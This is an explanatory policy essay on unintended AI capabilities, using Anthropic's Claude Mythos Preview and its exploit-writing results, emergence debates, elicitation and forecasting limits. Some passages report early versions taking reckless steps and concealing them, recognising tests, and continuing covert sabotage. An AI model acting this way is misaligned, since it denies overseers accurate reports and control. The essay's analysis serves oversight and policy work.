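# Who should govern AI systems whose capabilities were not intended and are not understood

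## What an unintended capability is

Companies that build large AI models choose the data a model learns from and the score it learns to raise, but they do not choose each skill it ends up with. Some of these skills are ones nobody asked for, and a few of those are dangerous. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and chose not to release to the general public.

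Claude Mythos Preview is unusually good at breaking into software. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is working code that uses it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model, when a user told it to, found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major web browser. One flaw it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning. The team wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," and attributed them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

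Anthropic measured the jump against Claude Opus 4.6, its previous frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). The figures below come from that first account and from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results that accompanied the new model. The last row comes from *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, a follow-up six weeks later by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026).

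| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox 147 browser | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181 | Carlini and colleagues |
| Complete takeovers of fully patched open-source programs, from about 7,000 entry points | 0 | 10 | Carlini and colleagues |
| CyberGym: share of 1,507 known flaws reproduced from a description | 0.67 | 0.83 | Anthropic |
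| ExploitGym: working exploits for 898 known flaws, two hours each | 15 | 157 | Cheng and colleagues |

Scores changed least on CyberGym, the only test here that doesn't require an exploit. The model only has to trigger a flaw already described to it. So the large improvement was mostly in turning flaws into attacks. The Firefox figure needs some care because the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits what an attacker can reach, and almost every success used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Overall, it exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, unreliably.

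Outsiders broadly agree. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found a step up in a field that was already improving fast. Epoch AI, an independent research group, reviewed all the public evidence it could find. Its report, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the advance in writing exploits was clear, at about seven months ahead of trend, but that the advance in finding flaws was much less clear.

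### How a model comes by its abilities

A conventional program follows instructions written by a programmer. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Nobody sets these weights by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than a hundred independent experts, describes how developers set them in stages.

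In pre-training, the developer trains the network to predict what comes next in an immense amount of text. Each time the network is wrong, an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Post-training then relies largely on reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer and the training process rewards or penalises it. The reward sometimes reflects human raters' preferences. For mathematics and programming, it can come from automatically checking whether the answer is correct. Developers then often turn the model into an agent by adding scaffolding, software that lets it plan, use a browser or a command line, and carry out tasks with many steps.

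A model acquires its abilities in training without anyone listing them, and nobody could specify most of them. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) uses the example of recognising cats. A network that has learned from enough pictures will recognise cats it has never seen, but the general "cat" pattern it relies on is spread across its weights, and no one can restate it as rules. Training for a broad goal also produces far more abilities than a list would. Anything that helps predict the next line of a legal brief or a computer program lowers the error, so the model learns some law and some programming without anyone specifying them. Customers want general-purpose models for tasks the developer never thought of, but the same method will also produce skills the developer would rather have left out.

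"Not explicitly trained" therefore excludes less than it seems to, because it describes only what the training rewarded. The training text could still have included hacking. When Carlini and colleagues had the model exploit some already published Linux flaws, it referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs, and they acknowledge that the techniques it combines are well known in the field. Anthropic's training mix is also proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how close its coding exercises came to security work and have only the company's word that the skill was unintended.

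### Four things that "emergent" can mean

Carlini and colleagues wrote that the skills had "emerged", the usual word in the field. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) records the word's popular sense, that a model suddenly displays capabilities nobody explicitly taught it once it is made larger. This combines two claims, that the capabilities appear suddenly with scale and that nobody explicitly taught them, and readers tend to infer a third, that they are mysterious. Four narrower terms are more useful.

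- An unintended capability is one the designers did not aim at in training.
- An unpredicted capability is one nobody forecast before it was observed.
- An unexplained capability is one whose internal workings nobody can yet describe.
- An undetected capability is one the model has but no test has yet shown.

Any of these can be true without the others. Designers wanted and expected cat recognition and can measure it, but they cannot explain it. Havlík quotes Anthropic researchers on the general problem that they understand exactly the arithmetic each artificial neuron performs, but not why these calculations together produce the behaviour they see.

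An ability can also be unpredicted even when it is wanted and partly understood. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), researchers trained language models from different random starting weights. Abilities appeared abruptly, at different points in different runs, and more often in larger models. Each appeared as the network learned at least one attention pattern (roughly, which earlier words to use) that the researchers could interpret, and copying the learned patterns into an earlier version of the network could make the ability appear sooner. A team that wanted such an ability could test for it throughout training and explain much of it afterwards, but could not have predicted which run would develop it or when.

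*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) discusses OthelloGPT, the nearest real case of a capability that is unintended but understood. Researchers trained the network only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, and it formed an internal representation of the board. Nobody had asked for that, though anyone who thought about what predicting legal moves requires might have guessed it, and researchers could find and read the representation. The explanation is still partial. A later study described the same internals as a "bag of heuristics", and the evidence that the board representation drives the choice of moves is weak.

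A capability can go undetected even when it was intended and is understood. Suppose an engineer builds a tiny network to add two numbers, knows what every weight does, and passes it to a tester who types the numbers as words instead of digits. The network fails the test, and the tester records that it cannot add. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. A test measures only performance. Grading errors can also hide a capability. Anthropic found that its own grading of Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, had counted some correct solutions as failures.

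The hacking skill of Mythos Preview was unintended, if Anthropic is right about its own training. It remains unexplained in the sense used here, because "general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy" describes a cause in training but not the mechanism inside the network. It is less clear whether the skill was unpredicted. In March 2026 Anthropic published a post on its work with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, saying that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them and that this gap was unlikely to "last very long". That looks like a forecast of at least the direction of the change, if not its size. But according to the System Card, an early version of Mythos Preview had been in use inside the company since 24 February, so Anthropic may already have seen the gap narrow when it wrote the post.

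An unintended capability may still be predicted. A doctor who prescribes a drug does not intend the nausea but knows that it may follow. A team can also train models for a skill for years and still be surprised when one acquires it, so even intended capabilities may be unpredicted.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is something a model can do given a suitable prompt, suitable tools and enough attempts, while a propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. The exploit counts above are capability results, since in every case somebody asked for an exploit. They don't measure how often the model would attack a system without being told to.

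Researchers measure capabilities and propensities differently. In the standard statistical model of test-taking, the chance of success on an item is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b)), where θ is the subject's ability and b is the item's difficulty, so more ability always raises the chance of success. With a propensity such as risk aversion, either too little or too much can hurt performance. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that evaluators have mostly reported simple averages of a bias or tendency because they lacked a proper model of propensities. It offers one that includes the ability curve as a special case. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses a two-sided curve of this kind, giving each test item an interval with a lower and an upper bound. Researchers use instructions to shift the model along a scale from −3 to +3, score its answers against the intervals, and estimate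 where it sits. The traits tested so far include risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions on subjects the model knows nothing about. The method is new, but developers already test for particular tendencies more directly. For example, Anthropic ran evaluations of whether Mythos Preview would take destructive or reckless actions in pursuit of users' goals. One used resampled transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

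The distinction explains two statements in the System Card that look contradictory. Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, meaning it behaved most like the company wants, but also said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. The card compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger because they hire him for harder climbs. In rare cases, early versions took reckless steps to finish a user's task, and a few times they seemed to conceal it. A bad tendency that appears less often can still do more damage if the model is far more skilled and people have stopped watching it closely.

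### Three claims of emergence

Krakauer and colleagues sort researchers' claims of emergence in language models into three types, and the four terms help clarify what each type means.

Some claims concern abilities that improve sharply with scale. In one much-cited result on three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters (roughly, weights) scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. The claim is that the ability was unpredicted, because the smaller models' scores showed no trend to extrapolate. Critics reply that for some abilities the jump disappears under a smoother scoring method. Other claims are about intention, and concern abilities that a model was not specifically trained for, such as analogical or legal reasoning. The remaining claims are that a model has formed an internal "world model", as OthelloGPT may have done. These fit poorly with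 the others, because anyone who can point to such a structure has started to explain the capability.

Undetected capabilities can undermine the claims about scale and intention, although none of the three is about them. Krakauer and colleagues list the assumptions behind such claims: that the capability is new and general, that it does not rest on memorised text or other shortcuts, that simpler models lack it, and that it was unexpected given the model's size and data. In September 2025 they judged that nobody had conclusively verified any of these assumptions.

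Memorisation is a poor explanation for the new flaws Mythos Preview found, because flaws that nobody had reported could not have been in its training text. This is largely why Carlini and colleagues turned to hunting for new ones. The evidence that simpler models lacked the same ability is weaker. Epoch AI cites a claim by the start-up AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than searching a whole codebase for it, so this is limited evidence that those models could have found the flaws themselves. But the maintainers of curl, which is very heavily audited, had already run several AI scanners over their code, and Mythos Preview then found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Some of the flaw-finding ability that seemed new in April was probably an older ability that nobody had spent much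 money looking for. There is much stronger evidence that the ability to write exploits was new.

Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word "emergence" for cases where a network has formed a new, compressed internal description and relies on it, which its outward behaviour alone cannot establish. Havlík thinks deep networks do show genuine emergence, of the kind found in physics and biology. A regulator does not need to resolve this dispute, because neither answer settles whether anyone intended, foresaw or tested for a skill.

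### Hard cases

Whether a capability was unintended is less clear when the developer wanted the skill in general but not in its dangerous form. Anthropic clearly wanted its models to find and repair software flaws, since by March 2026 it was offering customers a product that did so. Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. The two skills are hard to separate even in defensive work, because a working exploit is the best proof that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI partly credits this for the model's low rate of false alarms. The skill was intended if it is described as "understanding software flaws", but not if it is described as "taking over a browser". A developer free to choose the description could therefore label almost any danger unintended. It is more sensible to describe the capability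 at the level where the harm would occur, and to admit that "unintended" in this sense is a weak excuse when the developer knows that the wanted and unwanted skills arrive together.

Users discover skills too. Two companies with early access, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, noted that Mythos Preview could chain several minor bugs into one serious attack, which helped them decide which minor bugs to fix. Anthropic had already described such chains, so the companies had found a new use for a known capability. If Anthropic had not known about it, the capability would have gone undetected until a customer happened to find it, and if that customer had kept quiet, it would have remained undetected by everyone else. Calling a capability undetected therefore requires saying by whom. What looks like the model's skill may also be the user's. When Anthropic followed up early reports that the model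 had made major research contributions on its own, it found that in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

The last case is a skill that appears only when someone adds tools. ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of them, and that no other model did so in the standard set-up. One other model on the public scoreboard managed 2 of the 41, but only with a proprietary scaffold. Since a capability is what a model can do when suitably equipped, those two successes count, and a tester without the scaffold would have missed them. Elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do through prompts, tools or further training, has no natural stopping point. Outside testers of Mythos Preview found that its hacking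 performance was still rising when they reached their limit on the amount of text it could process, so the System Card treats their results as a lower bound.

If we credit a model with everything it can do with tools, however, every model counts as capable of everything, because even a weak model can run a script that already contains the exploit. A rough check is to give a weaker model the same tools. If it does as well, the capability came from the tools.

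### Which question each notion raises

Each notion raises different policy questions. If a skill was unintended, the questions are who should answer for harm nobody planned and who had the authority to set the training goal. If it was unpredicted, they are how much anyone must know before using a system and whether lawmakers can wait for evidence. If a skill is unexplained, somebody has to decide what may stand in for understanding, perhaps a record of good test results or limits on where the system may operate. Undetected skills raise questions of access, including who may test a model, with what tools, for how long after release, and whom they must tell when they find something. Propensity determines how much a model may do without supervision, a question the company faces well before any customer sees the model.

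## How far new capabilities can be predicted and found

Before training a large language model, a developer can predict fairly accurately how well it will guess the next piece of text. The model's error at this task, called its loss, falls along a smooth curve as the developer adds computing power, data and parameters. This curve, called a scaling law, has held over several orders of magnitude. But the developer can't use it to predict whether the next model will be able to take over a browser.

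In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, all at Anthropic, compared predicting a model's performance to predicting the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the conditions on a given day. Any single task is a tiny part of what a model can produce, so performance on it can change quickly while the average changes smoothly. Their examples included the jump in three-digit addition and the results of Gopher, a family of models from Google's AI lab DeepMind. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%, every Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the one with 280 billion scored 60%. The researchers worried that because a predictable loss makes a larger model a fairly safe investment, companies keep building larger models without being able to foresee which particular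 skills they will have.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper lists dozens of cases. One is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell how a word's meaning changes between sentences. OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the reason, and suggested trying a different design. PaLM, a later Google model with 540 billion parameters, beat chance without that redesign, so even GPT-3's own developers had misjudged what more scale would do.

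### The metric argument

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a task has ten steps and an answer counts only when every step is right. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of success is the per-step accuracy raised to the tenth power.

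| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

The improvement from 0.5 to 0.8 is twice as large as the one from 0.8 to 0.95, but it barely raises the final score above zero. A tester who tried the weakest model a hundred times would most likely see no successes and conclude that it lacked the ability.

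Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to the scaling laws. They assume that a model with N parameters has a loss of (N/c)^α on each token (a word or part of one), where c is a constant and α is negative. Its chance of getting a token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly with N. Its chance of getting a whole answer of n tokens right is roughly that number to the power of n. For a long answer, this chance stays near zero as N grows, then rises sharply. They acknowledge that tokens are not independent, but treating them as if they were gives curves much like the published ones.

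They checked this on GPT-3 and its close relatives. The ability to add four-digit numbers seemed to arrive suddenly when they gave credit only for fully correct sums, but improved smoothly when they counted the wrong digits in the same answers. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models performed above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives full marks or none for a multiple-choice answer, and the other requires the output to match the target exactly.

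Wei and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They thought the lack of partial credit was "at best an incomplete explanation" for the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a chain of correct steps. They also found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved in small models while the headline scores were still flat, but they could not use this to predict the model size at which the scores would rise sharply.

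*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to the smoother metrics. For multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the correct answers. But this score can improve when the model has learned nothing about the questions. On four-option questions, a model that always puts 25% on each option and a model that always puts 100% on option A are both right a quarter of the time, but the first has a Brier score of 0.75 and the second 1.5, where lower is better. A smooth curve in such a metric might therefore reflect less confident guessing rather than gradual growth in the ability.

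### What repeated training runs add

Most of this early evidence came from training one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from hundreds of random starting points on sums with numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them at 40 digits. At many sizes the networks split into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that mostly had not. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. Anyone training one model at each size could have seen either a smooth trend or a sudden jump, depending on luck.

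The split remained when the team replaced pass-or-fail scoring with a continuous measure of error. It also appeared in a more realistic experiment. The team scrambled the last layers of Qwen2.5, a family of language models, 80 times and trained each copy further on a mix of news and exam questions. With 10% exam questions, every copy of the larger model learned to answer in the required format, but only some copies of the smaller model did, while the rest stayed near zero.

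So a finer metric doesn't always smooth out the jump, but there is often no particular model size at which the ability appears either. These results come from small networks and partly retrained ones, so it's uncertain how much carries over to frontier models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports a similar result, again with small models. Some of its smallest models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did. If the pattern holds at the frontier, chance would matter most for skills that models are only just becoming able to learn, which are the ones people want to forecast. A developer who can afford only one full training run would see only one of the possible outcomes.

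Predictions for single tasks are also less reliable than the smooth average suggests. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance fell with scale, went up and down, showed no trend, was too noisy to interpret, or improved suddenly. Results also depended on the experimental set-up, with scores on a common-sense quiz rising and falling in one group's experiments but following a smooth curve in another's.

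Lourie and colleagues say that this describes current practice and that better methods may help, and there has been some progress. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict task scores from a model's losses on individual tokens, without assuming the shape of the curve. Across 66 tasks, it beat a standard scaling-law method by 44% on average. The new method still needs a test for each task, so nobody can use it to predict a skill they haven't thought to measure.

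The argument over suddenness isn't finished. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), published in October, still describes it as contested.

### Smooth curves and sudden harms

*AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, presented the metric argument as good news about risk. In it, Schaeffer said that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. This doesn't follow, because many harms are all-or-nothing. An exploit that gets nine of ten steps right usually gives the attacker nothing. For harms like that, exact success is a more realistic metric than partial credit.

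A moderate gain in a model's average progress through a cyberattack can bring a much larger increase in the risk to the network's owner, as one British test of Claude Mythos Preview shows. The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the earlier models, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, just over a third more, and took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts.

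The chance of success also depends on whether the attacker can try again. At 0.5 accuracy per step, the ten-step task succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, but an attacker who can make a thousand attempts without consequence has a better than 60% chance of succeeding at least once. A model can therefore become dangerous well before it looks competent if failed attempts have no consequences, but the danger comes later if they set off an alarm and the defenders respond. AISI's network had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts, so its results are closer to the case where the attacker can retry freely.

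Regulators can still use the metric argument to get earlier warning. If testers count the steps a model completes, they can see it getting closer to a full attack before it manages one. A regulator who waits for the first full success will have much less time to act. But someone has to pick the right attack in advance, break it into steps, and judge how many steps short of complete is too close.

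### Whether Mythos Preview broke the trend

Epoch AI tried to settle this by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and comparing each new model with a straight line fitted to progress since early 2025. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from a few harder tests, including ExploitGym and ExploitBench. Both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests, so those tests could not distinguish between them.

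Some of the public disagreement arose because there were two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version that was about level with GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

The index mostly measures the ability to write exploits. Epoch AI had no benchmark for finding flaws that was still hard enough, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities publicly recorded at 21 organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Some of the increase may reflect more searching, because Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to use the model.

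AISI ran its own tests, including capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level challenges, and Mythos Preview succeeded at 73%. AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability.

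AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI thought the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. In a year, the tasks would get about 2.8 times longer on the old estimate and nearly six times longer on the new one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether they are an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

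The suite also can't measure how far the models beat the trend, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Its true time horizon could be slightly beyond what the suite can measure or far beyond it. AISI later received a newer version of the model, with the same public name, and tested it on the simulated networks. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a second network that no model had finished before, in three of ten.

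These findings are good evidence that exploit writing departed from its trend, but weaker than two separate confirmations would be, because they rest partly on the same tests: Epoch AI's index includes AISI's challenges and networks. GPT-5.5, from a different company, also beat AISI's trend, which suggests that the departure wasn't limited to Anthropic. But the trend had already steepened once in the months before, so a forecaster still using the November estimate would have been more surprised than one who had updated it. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, but one model isn't enough to tell whether the faster pace had ended.

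### Why tests miss capabilities

One common reason tests miss capabilities is that testers stop too early. An agent uses tokens to reason and act, and most tests limit how many it can use. AISI capped its time-horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens per task to compare models over time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the cap to 50 million would increase the time horizon of the best recent models from roughly 2 hours to 14. Agents needed a budget of at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported that no model could finish it.

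The token cap distorts the trend as well as the individual scores, because newer models make better use of a large budget. Over the past year, the fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so the measured pace of progress depends partly on the cap the tester chooses.

Raising the token budget is expensive. In earlier work, AISI found that each doubling of tokens adds about the same amount to the success rate, so even modest gains on hard tasks need exponentially more tokens. Extra tokens help most where the agent can check its own work, as it can when it runs code or tries an exploit, so testers with small budgets probably miss the most in hacking. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model levelled off within the usual budget.

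### Gains added after training

Even a thorough test covers a model only as it was on the day of the test, with the tools the tester had. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes what other people can add to a model later.

- More computing power when the model runs. A new technique of this kind brought Qwen3-4B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
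- Tools and scaffolding. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown vulnerability. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built its own complex scaffold around Claude Code.
- Restricted assets, such as classified data or undisclosed vulnerabilities. A developer without them can't test what the model would do with them, though a government might.

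The ten-step task shows how a modest addition can matter so much. The model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task 11% of the time. With a tool that detects a failed step and lets the model try it once more, accuracy on each step rises to 96% and the chance of completing the task rises to 66%, without retraining. A good scaffold also costs little compared with a training run, and anyone can copy it once someone publishes the method.

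Improvements in the underlying model may still matter more than improvements in scaffolding. That seems largely true of exploit writing in 2026, since Mythos Preview far outscored Opus 4.6 on the same tests. Goemans and colleagues don't dispute that model improvements matter, and want their proposals to supplement tests of the model. A better model also lets a scaffold do more, so the two kinds of gain add to each other.

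Since elicitation has no natural stopping point, they also suggest a more manageable aim, which is to estimate what a given kind of actor, with given resources, could get out of a model in a given time. Testers can do this at least roughly, but the estimate goes out of date as computing gets cheaper and scaffolds improve.

### Tests that the model recognises, and behaviour seen only in use

A model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Drawing on Anthropic's own documents, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) report in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. This happened more often in the scenarios that matter most for control, such as those about resisting shutdown or working with a lot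 of autonomy.

The 29% figure bears mainly on propensity, since a model that recognises a test of its honesty might pass without being honest elsewhere. Good behaviour in such a test is therefore weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, although the figure doesn't show that recognising the test made this model behave better. A model could in principle also hide a capability by failing on purpose, but the figure isn't evidence that this one did.

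Whether a test reveals a behavior also depends on where the test starts. When AISI gave Mythos Preview ordinary research tasks, the model didn't spontaneously sabotage them. When AISI started it partway through a task in which sabotage was already under way, it continued the sabotage twice as often as its predecessors did, and mostly covertly.

Other behaviour takes longer to appear than a test lasts. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it let the model work more widely as an agent inside the company. Anthropic reports that the review missed the most concerning behaviour, which monitoring caught later, during internal use. The company was most worried about long runs with network access, which are hard to reproduce in a day. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic says the final version is greatly improved.

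Users can also stumble on abilities that no tester looked for. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found that they could get it to discuss any topic with the right inputs. A developer can test for the dangers it has thought of and hire others to think of more, but users will always try more things than testers do.

### What can be forecast

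Forecasts of general progress used to be poor but have improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters badly underestimated how fast models would improve on MMLU and on a set of mathematics problems. They did so again in a follow-up for 2023, and AI experts underestimated progress even more. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks but underestimated the growth in companies' revenue.

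Simple extrapolation also does quite well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models and tests on a single scale and finds steady improvement at the frontier. A forecast made this way in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress. The models that advanced the frontier after that date were all reasoning models, a new kind that works through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four broad measures and also points to reasoning models as the cause. So extrapolation works until someone finds a better way to build models, but it can't predict when that will happen.

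AI may now be speeding up its own development, which would change the trends again. METR, a non-profit that measures AI autonomy, assessed Anthropic's research in autumn 2026 and estimated that progress there had about doubled, according to Globaia, an educational website. Forecasts of AI progress also rely on limited data. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as a forecast of AI milestones but became an audit of the evidence. Few records gave both a model's capabilities and the resources behind it, benchmarks changed between versions, and many observations came from a handful of sources.

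A regulator can therefore plan on broad capabilities continuing to rise over the next year, with a serious chance that they rise faster than the current trend. It can also track a model's progress toward a named skill that has a good step-by-step test, but it can't predict when the model will acquire it. AISI says its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how well these skills would work against defended systems. For a skill that nobody has named, there is no trend to extrapolate. In February 2026, someone with AISI's figures could have predicted with some confidence that models would be completing longer hacking tasks by the summer, but not that the clearest leap would be in writing exploits or that it would come in April.

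## How much must be known before a system is used or a rule is made

In most countries a company can sell new software without first showing that it is safe, but it can't sell a new medicine until it has run trials. The difference is who bears the burden of proof, meaning who has to produce the evidence and who loses if there isn't any. A product that might be dangerous can still be sold if it is software, but not if it is a medicine that hasn't been tested.

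Developers have to decide how much to know about a frontier model before they use or release it, and governments have to decide how much to know before they make a rule about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the government's problem the evidence dilemma. Models change quickly and evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so an early rule may be useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed to those risks.

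People can easily demand more evidence for a rule than for a release, or the reverse. If they require proof of harm before any rule but accept a few weeks of tests before a release, they put nearly all of the burden on the public. Requiring proof of safety before a release, while being willing to pass a law based on a thought experiment, puts nearly all of it on the developer.

### Three grades of understanding

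A harbour master who has logged the time of high water for thirty years has a record of past behaviour. With a good tide table, she can also reliably predict when high water will come next year and estimate her likely error. But she cannot use the record or the table to predict how the tide will change once somebody builds a barrier across the estuary. She would need to understand the mechanism, which here means gravity and the way water moves through a channel.

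Knowing the mechanism is the most useful of the three when conditions change, but it doesn't guarantee prediction. Meteorologists know the physics of the atmosphere but can't forecast the weather on a given day two months ahead.

Developers of frontier models know mostly how the models have behaved so far. They can reliably predict a model's average error in training, but not its particular skills, and they understand only parts of how it works internally.

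Medicine shows that people can reasonably use something without knowing how it works. American regulators approved metformin, a common drug for type 2 diabetes, in 1994, and researchers still disagree about how it lowers blood sugar. Since 1962, US law has required drug companies to show in controlled trials that a drug works, but not to explain how. Because these trials randomly assign patients to the drug or a comparison group, doctors can predict the drug's effect on similar patients with a known margin of error.

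AI developers have nothing as good. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, contrast medicine, with its stronger scientific foundations and its randomised trials, with AI, which still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. Better tests would narrow that gap, but the comparison also fails in ways that better tests won't fix:

- A pill doesn't gain new effects when somebody writes software for it. Drugs do interact with other drugs, but a model's users can keep adding tools that didn't exist when the testers did their work.
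- A pill can't respond to being in a trial. Patients can, which is why researchers hide from them who is getting the real drug. Testers have no dependable way to hide a test from a model.
- Side effects mostly strike patients one at a time. Copies of a model share the same flaws, and one user who finds a flaw can tell thousands of others how to use it.

The case of metformin suggests that not knowing how a product works is acceptable when the product stays the same, the test resembles the use, and someone keeps monitoring it afterwards. A model that answers questions about recipes comes close enough to meeting these conditions, but an agent with access to a company's servers doesn't, because its tools and instructions change from week to week.

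### What interpretability could explain in late 2026

Interpretability researchers look inside the network for the missing mechanism, and they have had successes on narrow tasks. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced which individual neurons (the network's basic calculating units) affect a given answer. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. When a question named a city and asked for the capital of its state, small groups of neurons handled the intermediate step of working out the state, and adjusting those neurons could change the model's answer.

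That is still far from explaining how a model writes an exploit. Frontier models have billions or trillions of parameters, and the *International AI Safety Report* warns that methods for explaining them need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them badly. The website of the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic publishes this research, still says of AI models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

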